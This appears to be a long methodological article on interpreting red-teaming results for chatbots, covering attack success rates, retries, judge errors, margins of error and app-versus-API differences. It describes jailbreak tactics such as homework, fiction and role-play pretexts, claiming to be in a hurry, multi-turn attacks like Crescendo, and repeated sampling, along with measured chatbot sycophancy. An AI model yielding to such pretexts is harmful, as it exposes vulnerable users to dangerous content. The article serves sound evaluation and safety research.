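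The Institute takes money from the technology industry, including companies whose products it assesses, and says it keeps full editorial control. Its assessment is also of limited use for studying pretexts. In the examples Fowler describes, the testers posed as teenagers in trouble and told ChatGPT so. They were checking whether it would respond properly to an honest user, not whether it would keep refusing one who lied.

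### Before and after a change of framing

The Center's October 2026 test comes closest to measuring what the later steps of the escalation add. Its researchers asked the free version of ChatGPT 30 questions from each of the four teenage accounts, one registered in each of the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They opened a new conversation for every question and covered the same three subjects as in 2025. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful.

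The researchers then returned to the 71 answers they had judged safe and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. Further conversation produced harmful answers in 49 of those 71 tests (69%), bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). The total could have been higher, because OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through and the researchers counted its unfinished attempts as safe.

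Here the plain request and the later framings finally have separate counts. The other investigations report one or the other, or combine them:

| Test | How the testers asked at first | What followed a refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025, in the app | Mostly plain questions | An innocent purpose | 45 of 60 questions drew a harmful answer |
| The same questions through the API | Mostly plain questions | Nothing | 638 of 1,200 replies were harmful |
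| Schoene and Canca | A stated intention to self-harm | An academic purpose | 4 of 6 products failed on self-harm, 2 of 6 on suicide |
| The Center and CNN | Distress, then an interest in violence | No innocent purpose reported | About 75% of 720 replies helped |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Messages from teenagers, some in crisis | No innocent purpose reported | ChatGPT missed over a quarter of necessary referrals |
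| The Center, October 2026 | Plain questions | Often homework, research or fiction | 49 of 120 harmful at first, 98 of 120 in the end |

The rise from 41% to 82% could still come partly from repetition, because a harmful answer at any point in the 20 minutes counted against ChatGPT even if a later answer was safe. The 2025 API data give a rough idea of how much difference repetition alone might make. Of the 562 safe replies in that test, 480 (85%) were answers to the 24 questions that never drew a harmful reply in 20 tries. Asking again in the same words would therefore have drawn a harmful answer after at most about 15% of the safe replies, compared with 69% in the 2026 follow-up.

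The two tests used different questions, different versions of ChatGPT and different ways of accessing it, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, chance is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Something in the follow-up conversations made a difference, whether it was the new purposes, the fiction, the build-up of earlier replies or a gradual shift to an easier question. The published counts don't separate these effects or show whether the homework pretext worked better than fiction.

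The fall from 53% in 2025 to 41% in 2026 is not a reliable measure of ChatGPT's progress, because the first figure comes from the API and the second from first answers in the app to a different set of questions. The 41% also seems at odds with the Institute's finding, published days before the retest, that ChatGPT generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This is probably because the two groups judged answers by different standards. The Center's 2025 definition of harm was broad enough to include answers that can increase the risk to a vulnerable teenager without giving instructions. In the Institute's own tests, ChatGPT also fell below the Institute's 95% threshold on three of the five severe harms that it treats as red lines.

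OpenAI said it was reviewing the Center's new findings and argued that the Center does not apply its method consistently across AI products. The retest covered only ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a competitor would have done better under the same pressure. OpenAI's argument is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by the result, but it doesn't affect the comparison between ChatGPT's first and later answers.

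Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety. The Center says its first investigation, *Fake Friend*, is helping the state's case, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

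## What does an attack success rate measure?

The 2025 test of ChatGPT through OpenAI's API gave a rate of 53%, and the October 2026 retest in the app gave 82%, but the two rates measure different things. The 53% is the share of replies that were harmful, while the 82% is the share of tests in which ChatGPT gave at least one harmful answer. An attack success rate is a share of goals, and each question in the 2025 test counts as one goal. The rate for the 2025 API data would therefore be 60%, because 36 of the 60 questions drew at least one harmful reply.

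Even a very small test leaves room for such choices. Suppose a tester asks the garden shop's chatbot for four essays and tries each of the three framings in a new chat:

| Essay | Polite request | School project | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawnmowers | Refused | Refused | Written |
| Greenhouses | Refused | Written | Refused |
| Roses | Refused | Refused | Written |
| Garden gnomes | Refused | Refused | Refused |

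The chatbot wrote an essay in three of the twelve chats (25%). The best single framing, role-play, worked for two of the four essays (50%), and at least one framing worked for three of the four (75%). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers had used the label "Top-1" for both of the last two kinds of rate.

### What the rate estimates

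Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. A poll counts the answers of a few people, but readers want to know about all voters. Similarly, a tester counts what happened with a particular set of requests, and readers draw a conclusion about how easily the chatbot fails. The rate is an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, and that probability depends on four choices:

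- the goals, meaning the whole range of requests that the test goals stand for
- the attacker's conditions, such as the type of access, the attempt budget and the chatbot's settings
- the success criterion, which defines exactly which replies are failures
- the way of combining attempts, such as counting a goal if any one of ten tries succeeds

If a tester changes any of these, the rate can rise or fall while the chatbot stays the same.

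Comparing two rates requires what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A larger test would not make up for a lack of either. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. In their medical example, a new drug can't be called better just because more patients survived for two years on it than survived for three years on the old one. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures the probability it stands for. If a tester wants to know how often the bookshop's chatbot reveals endings but counts every reply containing the word "murderer", the count is easy to repeat but measures leaked endings poorly.

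Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison between two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The first, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It succeeded for 89% of goals. The second adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and it succeeded for 31%. But the first attack drew 392 replies for each goal and the second drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so extra tries alone could explain the gap. The researchers suggest that a fairer comparison would also have given the second attack 392 tries, using strings it had already produced during its search.

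### How retries raise the rate

The arithmetic behind that 98% also applies to the three-step escalation. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, so the chance that it fails is 1 − p. If every try has the same chance and none affects the others, the chance that K tries all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times. At least one try succeeds in all other cases:

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

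If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, three tries succeed at least once 14% of the time, and thirty tries 79% of the time. A tester who sends a polite request, a school-project pretext and a role-play prompt has made three tries. If the cumulative success rate rises from 5% after the first step to 14% after the third, the changes in framing may have had no effect.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. An earlier study that sent the same requests to the same model only once had reported 31%. That study also tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. The best of them reached 88% on this model, but most stayed below 60%. Repeating a plain request therefore seemed to work about as well as the best jailbreak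 and better than most.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% is weak evidence about current chatbots, but the problem it illustrates applies to any model whose replies vary by chance. The comparison with the jailbreaks is only approximate because the two studies used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 2.0. That is very high, and a model can produce nonsense at such a setting.

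Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. They sent 50 plain requests to the same Llama 2 model. When they asked once, none of the replies counted as a success. When they asked 100 times, the result depended heavily on the judge:

| How they judged the replies | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
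|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model that rated how specific and convincing the reply was | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | About 42% |

This classifier and the one behind the 83% figure both came from the Generation Exploitation study, so if this one overcounted successful attacks, the 83% may be too high as well. But even 42% is far from zero, and the researchers had not changed the wording of the requests.

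The formula can also overestimate what retries achieve, because some goals are much harder than others. In the 2025 API test of ChatGPT, 24 of the 60 questions never drew a harmful reply in 20 tries. If every question had a 53% chance of drawing one on each try, all 60 would almost certainly have done so.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this by letting the chance of success vary between goals according to a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. With one such curve, the average chance is still 5%, but most goals are harder than average and a few are much easier. The success rate after K tries is then K ÷ (K + 19), which gives 14% for three tries, the same as before, but only 61% for thirty. A tester therefore can't work out the success rate for many tries from the average chance per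 try alone.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this variation when they changed the temperature of the larger Llama 2 model. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose much more, because fewer requests had almost no chance of succeeding. A tester who tried each request once would have noticed little difference between most of these settings.

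The formula doesn't strictly apply to retries within one conversation, because one attempt affects the next. But it still shows why a tester needs to know what success rate the same number of plain requests would have produced before attributing an increase to the new framing.

### How the judge's mistakes enter the rate

So far the calculations have assumed that the judge is always right. Suppose instead that a judge assesses one reply for each goal and sometimes makes mistakes. Three numbers then determine the rate that a tester should expect to report:

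- α is the true success rate, meaning the share of replies that really meet the success criterion.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those replies that the judge correctly flags.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of the other replies that the judge wrongly flags.

The judge correctly flags a share TPR × α of all replies. The remaining replies make up a share 1 − α, and the judge wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α). Adding the two gives

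expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each fail half the time. The judge is right about 80% of replies from both, but makes different kinds of mistake. For 100 replies from each system, their figures imply these counts:

| | Real failures flagged | Acceptable replies flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 38 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 46% |
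| System B | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, although the two are equally likely to fail. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, and neither does checking that the judge is equally accurate overall on each. The tester needs to know both of the judge's error rates for each system.

Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 as a failure, but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer.

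If a tester knows the error rates, the formula can be rearranged to recover the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For both systems in the example, this gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which uses human-labelled replies to estimate the two error rates. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the estimator becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell failures from acceptable replies. For example, if a judge flags 55% of real failures and 50% of acceptable replies, the denominator is only 0.05. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate then moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

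Some automated judges may be unreliable on the replies that matter most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies to plain requests and several kinds of attack. On an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges often did little better than guessing. One correctly judged 45% of a Llama model's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. The judges sometimes nearly all agreed on the wrong answer, so agreement between them was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

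These cases were unusually difficult because the researchers had kept only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. The four judges would presumably be more accurate on a normal mixture of replies. But an attack success rate is based on flagged replies, so poor accuracy among them is still a serious problem.

Retries make false alarms more damaging. Suppose a chatbot never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the tester collects 100 replies for each goal and the judge's errors are independent, about 63% of goals will have at least one false alarm, and the tester would report a 63% success rate.

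*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a similar effect for an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplies the rate by the share of flagged replies that are really harmful, so it doesn't add back harmful replies that the judge missed. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

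### Harmless requests and useless answers

Harmless requests can make an attack success rate misleading even when the judge follows its instructions perfectly. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues borrowed from an earlier study were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. In that study, 31% to 52% of them succeeded on the first try without a jailbreak, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

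Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the requests were innocuous. For example, one of those about adult content asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for only one request. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

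Many of the political requests asked whether the model could do something without giving it enough detail to do it. When one asked if Llama 3 could supply persuasive scripts for calling voters, it produced a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and district. Llama 3 refused the one request that would clearly have broken the policy. A judge that counted every other reply as a failure would have given it a failure rate of 90% in this category.

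The same problem can arise in a harmless test. If the garden shop allows its chatbot to discuss products, a question about which mower suits a small lawn isn't a restricted request. A tester who includes ten such questions among twenty goals may report that the chatbot broke its rule half the time, even though it was allowed to answer them.

Useless answers can also inflate an attack success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreak methods on three models. One method translates a request into a language with relatively little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back into English. It ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, by the simplest measure, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but last, with 2.7%, by the measure that also rated how specific and convincing the reply was. Of 50 selected replies from one model,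 31 merely translated the request back into English.

The stricter measure follows StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. A refusal scores zero. For any other reply, the judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the score is

(specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

Nguyen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it scored above 0.5, so the two ratings had to add up to more than six. If the garden shop's chatbot stopped refusing but wrote only that lawnmowers have a long and interesting history, the reply might get 1 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. It would then score 0.375 and not count as a success.

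Fiction seems especially hard to judge, which matters for the role-play step. One of the eight methods wraps the request in a science-fiction story. The trained classifier counted no successes for it in 150 cases, while the stricter measure counted 56 (37.3%). The classifier may have missed harmful content because it was in a story, or the stricter measure may have counted convincing fiction as usable information. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for these replies, so they couldn't tell which was more accurate.

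Researchers also disagree about whether a useless answer counts as a successful attack. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked for willingness to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. That criterion is sensible for testing whether a chatbot follows its rules, but measuring how much an attacker would gain requires a stricter one, which should produce a lower rate.

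### Five attacks on equal terms

In *MT-JailBench* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues measured how much budgets and judges affect published results. They ran five conversational attacks on the same 159 harmful goals. Crescendo moves gradually from harmless questions towards the goal, and Foot-in-the-Door builds on small concessions. Chain of Attack plans a series of messages that gradually approach the goal. ActorBreaker approaches it through people or things connected with the subject, and X-Teaming uses several cooperating models to plan and revise a conversation.

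They first gave each attack the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges per goal, and used the attack's own judge. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. Finally, they applied both changes together. On GPT-5, the success rates were:

| Attack | Original budget and judge | Equal budget | Three judges | Equal budget and three judges |
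|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 11.3%, while Crescendo's fell only from 24.1% to 18.3%, moving it from last to second among the five attacks. The falls also had different causes. Foot-in-the-Door lost very little under the smaller budget but nearly everything when other judges had to agree, whereas ActorBreaker lost more from the smaller budget.

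Under the smaller budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate was more than twice as high with its own judge as with Chain of Attack's judge, although the two judges gave similar results for most other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that judges designed for a particular attack may overstate its success.

The last column gives a fairer comparison than the first, but not necessarily a more accurate one. Requiring three judges to agree removes many false alarms, but it also discards real successes that only one or two of them recognise. A limit of ten exchanges suits some attacks better than others, and a real attacker might be willing to use more. Nguyen and colleagues found that rankings can be sensitive to such limits. In one experiment, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request beat the science-fiction method by 64% to 32%. After they changed the number of replies and simplified the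 rewriting method's search, it lost by 16% to 66%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of an attack most affects its success. Starting with Crescendo, they swapped in parts from the other attacks, first the method of writing messages, then the method of revising failed ones, and then the rules for when to continue, retry or restart. The method of writing messages accounted for most of the variation in success, and the other two parts made moderate differences.

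The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message based on the conversation so far, while the other three plan their messages in advance. That may explain their advantage, but the attacks also differ in other ways. The researchers changed one part at a time from a single starting point, so a different starting point could have given a different result. But when they combined Crescendo's messages with X-Teaming's methods of revision and control, the new attack beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. This is some evidence that the parts contribute similarly outside the original experiment.

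The results suggest that, for the three-step escalation, the wording of the messages matters more than the rules for moving to the next step, at least with equal budgets. They don't show whether a school-project pretext works better than role-play, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test framings separately.

An attack's success rate also depends on the target model, so the rate is only meaningful when the model is named. With the same limits and the same judge, X-Teaming's success rate was 96.2% on a small Mistral model and 0.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

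### How precise is a rate from 60 questions?

Even with a perfect judge and a clear definition of success, a rate is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for a 95% margin of error. For a rate r based on n independent results, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

The Center for Countering Digital Hate judged 638 of 1,200 API replies harmful, so r is 0.532. The replies came from only 60 questions, each sent 20 times, so they were not independent. If 19 replies to a question were harmful, the twentieth probably was too. The margin of 2.8 percentage points, calculated with n = 1,200, therefore makes the result look more precise than it is.

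In the extreme case, every repeat of a question would give the same result, so the researchers would learn nothing after the first reply to each question and n would be 60. The margin would be 12.6 points, more than four times as wide. Miller describes clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related replies, as a "sliding scale" between these two extremes. On one real benchmark, accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error.

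*GYROval* (2026) includes a formula for the cases in between, the statistician Leslie Kish's design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of replies per question and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same question, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. With 20 replies per question and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, and the margin rises from 2.8 to about 9 points.

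The published counts allow a better estimate. All the harmful replies came from 36 of the questions, so the correlation must have been roughly 0.76 or higher. That puts the margin between about 11 and 13 points, close to the extreme case.

This wide margin applies only if the aim is to say something about a larger population of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separate a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population that they represent. NIST's *New Report* on this work notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. For the ChatGPT test, the margins are:

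| What the researchers want to estimate | Margin around 53% |
|---|---|
| The rate if they sent the same 60 questions again | About 1.4 points or less |
| The rate for a wider population, if all 1,200 replies had come from different questions | 2.8 points |
| The rate for a wider population, given that they came from 60 questions | About 11 to 13 points |

The 2.8-point margin is thus too wide for these 60 questions and too narrow for questions in general. Sending each question another 20 times would barely reduce the margin for questions in general, because most of that uncertainty comes from which questions the researchers chose. With the same 1,200 replies, they could have achieved a 2.8-point margin for questions in general by writing 1,200 different questions and sending each once, though checking that many for relevance would have been a lot of work.

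Even the widest margin depends on the 60 questions being a random sample from a larger population. They probably aren't, because campaigners wrote them to investigate particular dangers. No formula can show how closely they resemble what teenagers ask. The margin also leaves out labelling mistakes and disagreements about what counts as harmful.

The rates for individual subjects are even more uncertain. The rate for eating disorders was 22 points higher than for suicide and self-harm, but each rate comes from only 20 questions. If repeats of a question were perfectly correlated, the margin of error on the difference would be about 30 points, so the difference would be too small to show that ChatGPT handles one subject worse in general. The questions about eating disorders may also have been easier to answer harmfully. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this problem to giving a student a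 beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another, then concluding from the marks that the student is better at the first.

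## What do the results establish about a deployed chatbot?

People who read a red-teaming result usually want to know more than a rate and its margin of error, perhaps whether the chatbot on their phone is safe or what its developer should fix. The same result can provide good evidence on one of these questions and almost none on another.

### What one failure proves

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR journalists posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports the results, and *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the test in detail. All five chatbots declined at first. The journalists got past most of the refusals by saying they were in a hurry,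 and within two or three prompts Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Gemini declined every time.

Each list shows that the product tested, at that time and with those settings, could produce such a reply. One example is enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot never does something. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, held the companies to that standard, arguing that a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

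One successful attempt shows that a chatbot can fail, but gives almost no information about how often it does. If the true success rate were below 5%, a single attempt would succeed less than 5% of the time. A tester who succeeds on the only attempt therefore has some reason to rule out rates that low, but any rate from 5% to 100% remains plausible. Even this lower limit doesn't hold if the tester made many attempts and published only the one that worked.

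The results also make it hard to tell which users would get the same reply. None of the chatbots gave the independent voter a list. That voter cared about the cost of living, while the other two voters cared about abortion rights and gun regulations, which may be easier to match to a candidate. With so few conversations, chance could also explain the difference.

The cause is uncertain too. The claim to be in a hurry, much like a school-project pretext, gave an innocent reason for asking again. But the journalists had also asked more than once and described the voter's preferences, so the lists don't show that the claim mattered.

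### What a clean result rules out

Suppose instead that the garden shop's chatbot refuses every essay a tester requests. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a chatbot has no failures in 60 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 4.9%. With no failures in 1,200 trials, the limit is 0.25%, which would still allow up to 2,500 failures per million similar requests.

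Both limits hold only if the trials are independent, so 1,200 replies to only 60 questions may support a limit closer to 5% than to 0.25%. They also hold only if the judge catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the limit roughly doubles.

Even a limit that meets these conditions applies only to the kind of request the tester sampled. If all 60 essay requests were polite and direct, the result gives no information about the retired gardener role-play, which might work every time. A clever attacker looks for such gaps. For example, the attackers that Huang and colleagues trained on each target exploited a weakness that old scripts almost never triggered in newer models.

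A persistent attacker can succeed without a new tactic. If the true failure rate is 0.25%, another 1,200 independent tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Zhang and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling messages from one fixed strategy could rival more elaborate ways of inventing new strategies, provided that the attack wrote good messages and had effective rules for when to retry. A tester who tries each tactic once and sees no failures has therefore ruled out less than the number of tactics might suggest.

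Passing a five-turn test also doesn't show that a chatbot's safeguards will hold in a longer conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. The company's example was a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but gives an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later.

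Chatbots do not always behave worse as a conversation gets longer, though. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. In the app, ChatGPT-4o's referrals to outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's started low and peaked near the end. The two models made referrals at similar rates overall, but a test that ended after five turns would probably have favoured the older model, ChatGPT-4o.

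### Which layer failed?

When the garden shop's chatbot writes the lawnmower essay in the voice of a retired gardener, the shop needs to know what to repair. The same conversation could have several explanations:

| Layer | What may have gone wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It gave the role-play priority over the instruction to discuss only orders | Train the model further or choose another |
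| System prompt | A software update left out the instruction | Restore the instruction |
| Output filter | It checks for offensive text but not for replies on other subjects | Add a check for the subject |
| Router, which chooses a model for each message | It sent the message to a cheaper model that follows instructions less reliably | Change the rules for choosing a model |

More than one of these could be true. If the tester reports only the essay, the shop might rewrite an instruction that was already clear and leave the real fault in place. The tester's old message might then fail because of the new wording, which would make the repair look successful.

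The essay shows that no layer of the system stopped it. A refusal shows only that at least one layer did, so it doesn't establish that the model itself would refuse. If the refusal came from a filter, the model behind it might have written the essay, and a second product built on the same model without the filter could fail much more often.

OpenAI's router is particularly difficult to study from outside. Kirgis and colleagues note that it can move sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, but that researchers cannot test this automatically on a large scale.

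Careful experiments can rule out some possibilities without settling the question. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers sent the same prompts through the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other, with memory off and a fresh browser session each time. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average across nine benchmarks, and its results were slightly more consistent when the researchers repeated a question.

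The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the app. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulated system prompts. This brought the API's consistency close to the app's, but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These figures are larger than 3.4 because they ignore the direction of each gap. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one comparison.

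The public system prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't rule out hidden instructions as a cause. The two routes could also have used different model versions, different servers or filters the researchers couldn't see. Even a controlled comparison with five runs per question leaves these possibilities open, so one successful role-play can't show which layer failed.

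### The app and the API

The midterm elections also led to a dispute over which product the testers had examined. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm, to put voters' questions to seven chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. In the October data, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. On voting questions, the rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

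Michael Aciman, a spokesperson for Anthropic, objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Meta and Google raised this objection in 2024, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Responding to an earlier test, they argued that their consumer chatbots would better reflect their work on election accuracy. Anthropic told the same reporters that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first. The objection can be correct, as AlgorithmWatch found when it tested chatbots on German state elections. Gemini was extremely effective at blocking election questions in a browser but lacked the same safeguards in the API.

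Web search is another reason to expect a difference. An API request normally comes without search unless the developer turns it on, and a model without search may repeat an old deadline. In Anthropic's own tests for the midterms, which used more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Searching can help a model find current information, though its answer may still be wrong.

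The nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence about this study than the precedents or the search figures. If it covered the same questions at about the same time, Anthropic's objection explains little of Claude's error rate. But the comparison was internal, and "comparable" could mean similar general quality rather than equal error rates. Anthropic has raised a reasonable doubt about the exact figure but has not shown that Claude's web answers were accurate.

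Other studies show why a tester can't settle such a dispute by assuming the app is always safer. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested sensitive statements on Gemini and ChatGPT and found that the web versions were more restrictive. According to Lantern, which summarises research on censorship, one of the study's judges flagged moderation in 18% of web replies, compared with 9% through Gemini's API and 13% through ChatGPT's.

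More restriction doesn't always mean better behaviour in other respects. One benchmark that Wang and colleagues used measures "moral sycophancy" by telling a model about a dispute from opposite sides and counting how often it agrees with both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about twice as often in the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) also found more sycophancy in the app for three of four models, but DeepSeek was much less sycophantic in the app on the moral measure. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which tested how far models accept a pseudo-scientific claim, found large gaps in both directions.

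| What the researchers measured | API | App or web | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5: moral sycophancy | 27.4% | 55.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek: moral sycophancy | 82.3% | 43.0% | *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* |
| Gemini 3 Pro: average score for a pseudo-scientific claim | 15.0 | 35.7 | *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast: score for the same kind of claim | 75 | Many zeros | *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* |

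These studies cover accuracy, agreement and moderation more than jailbreaks, so they can't be used to predict how an attack's success rate would change between the API and the app. They do show that the difference between the two can be large, and that its direction depends on the model and the behaviour. So the API test that found 53% of ChatGPT's replies harmful is good evidence about the API model but only indirect evidence about the app. The result still matters to anyone whose school or employer uses a chatbot built on that API.

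### Which version, and for whom?

Even in the app, "ChatGPT" or "Claude" can behave differently for different users. The paid and free versions of ChatGPT behaved differently in Schoene and Canca's test, and the age of a linked account was part of the dispute over parental alerts. Location may matter too. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to sensitive questions in 13 languages from 12 locations, and found substantial geographic variation in moderation. A chatbot that passes a test in London might therefore fail it in another country.

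Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that many chatbots now store a user's personal details, preferences and earlier conversations. Researchers often turn this memory off so that one test can't affect the next, but their tests then leave out users who have talked to a chatbot for months. Kirgis and colleagues, for instance, used temporary chats and could not test whether memory made ChatGPT more likely to reinforce a delusion.

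Products also change while keeping the same name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 through the API with an August benchmark of the same endpoint. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour, such as escalation and flattery, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, the balance had reversed. ChatGPT-4o's API results stayed about the same, so a general change in the testing method is a less likely explanation.

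Someone who tests a chatbot only once would miss such a change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social and political topics. Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% to 3.9% depending on the model. But GPT-4.1's refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September. According to Metaxa and Engler, the change in GPT-5 had disappeared a week later.

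Both changes coincided with political events, but the researchers could not show that OpenAI had changed a policy in response. Adjusting a filter or the model for some other reason could have had the same effect. Someone who tested the chatbot only during a week when it refused might have mistaken a temporary refusal for a permanent rule.

A product can change during a test. While States United was collecting answers to voters' questions for *AI and Elections*, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around February 2, 2026, more often for election questions than for some others. An average over the whole period would have combined two different kinds of answer.

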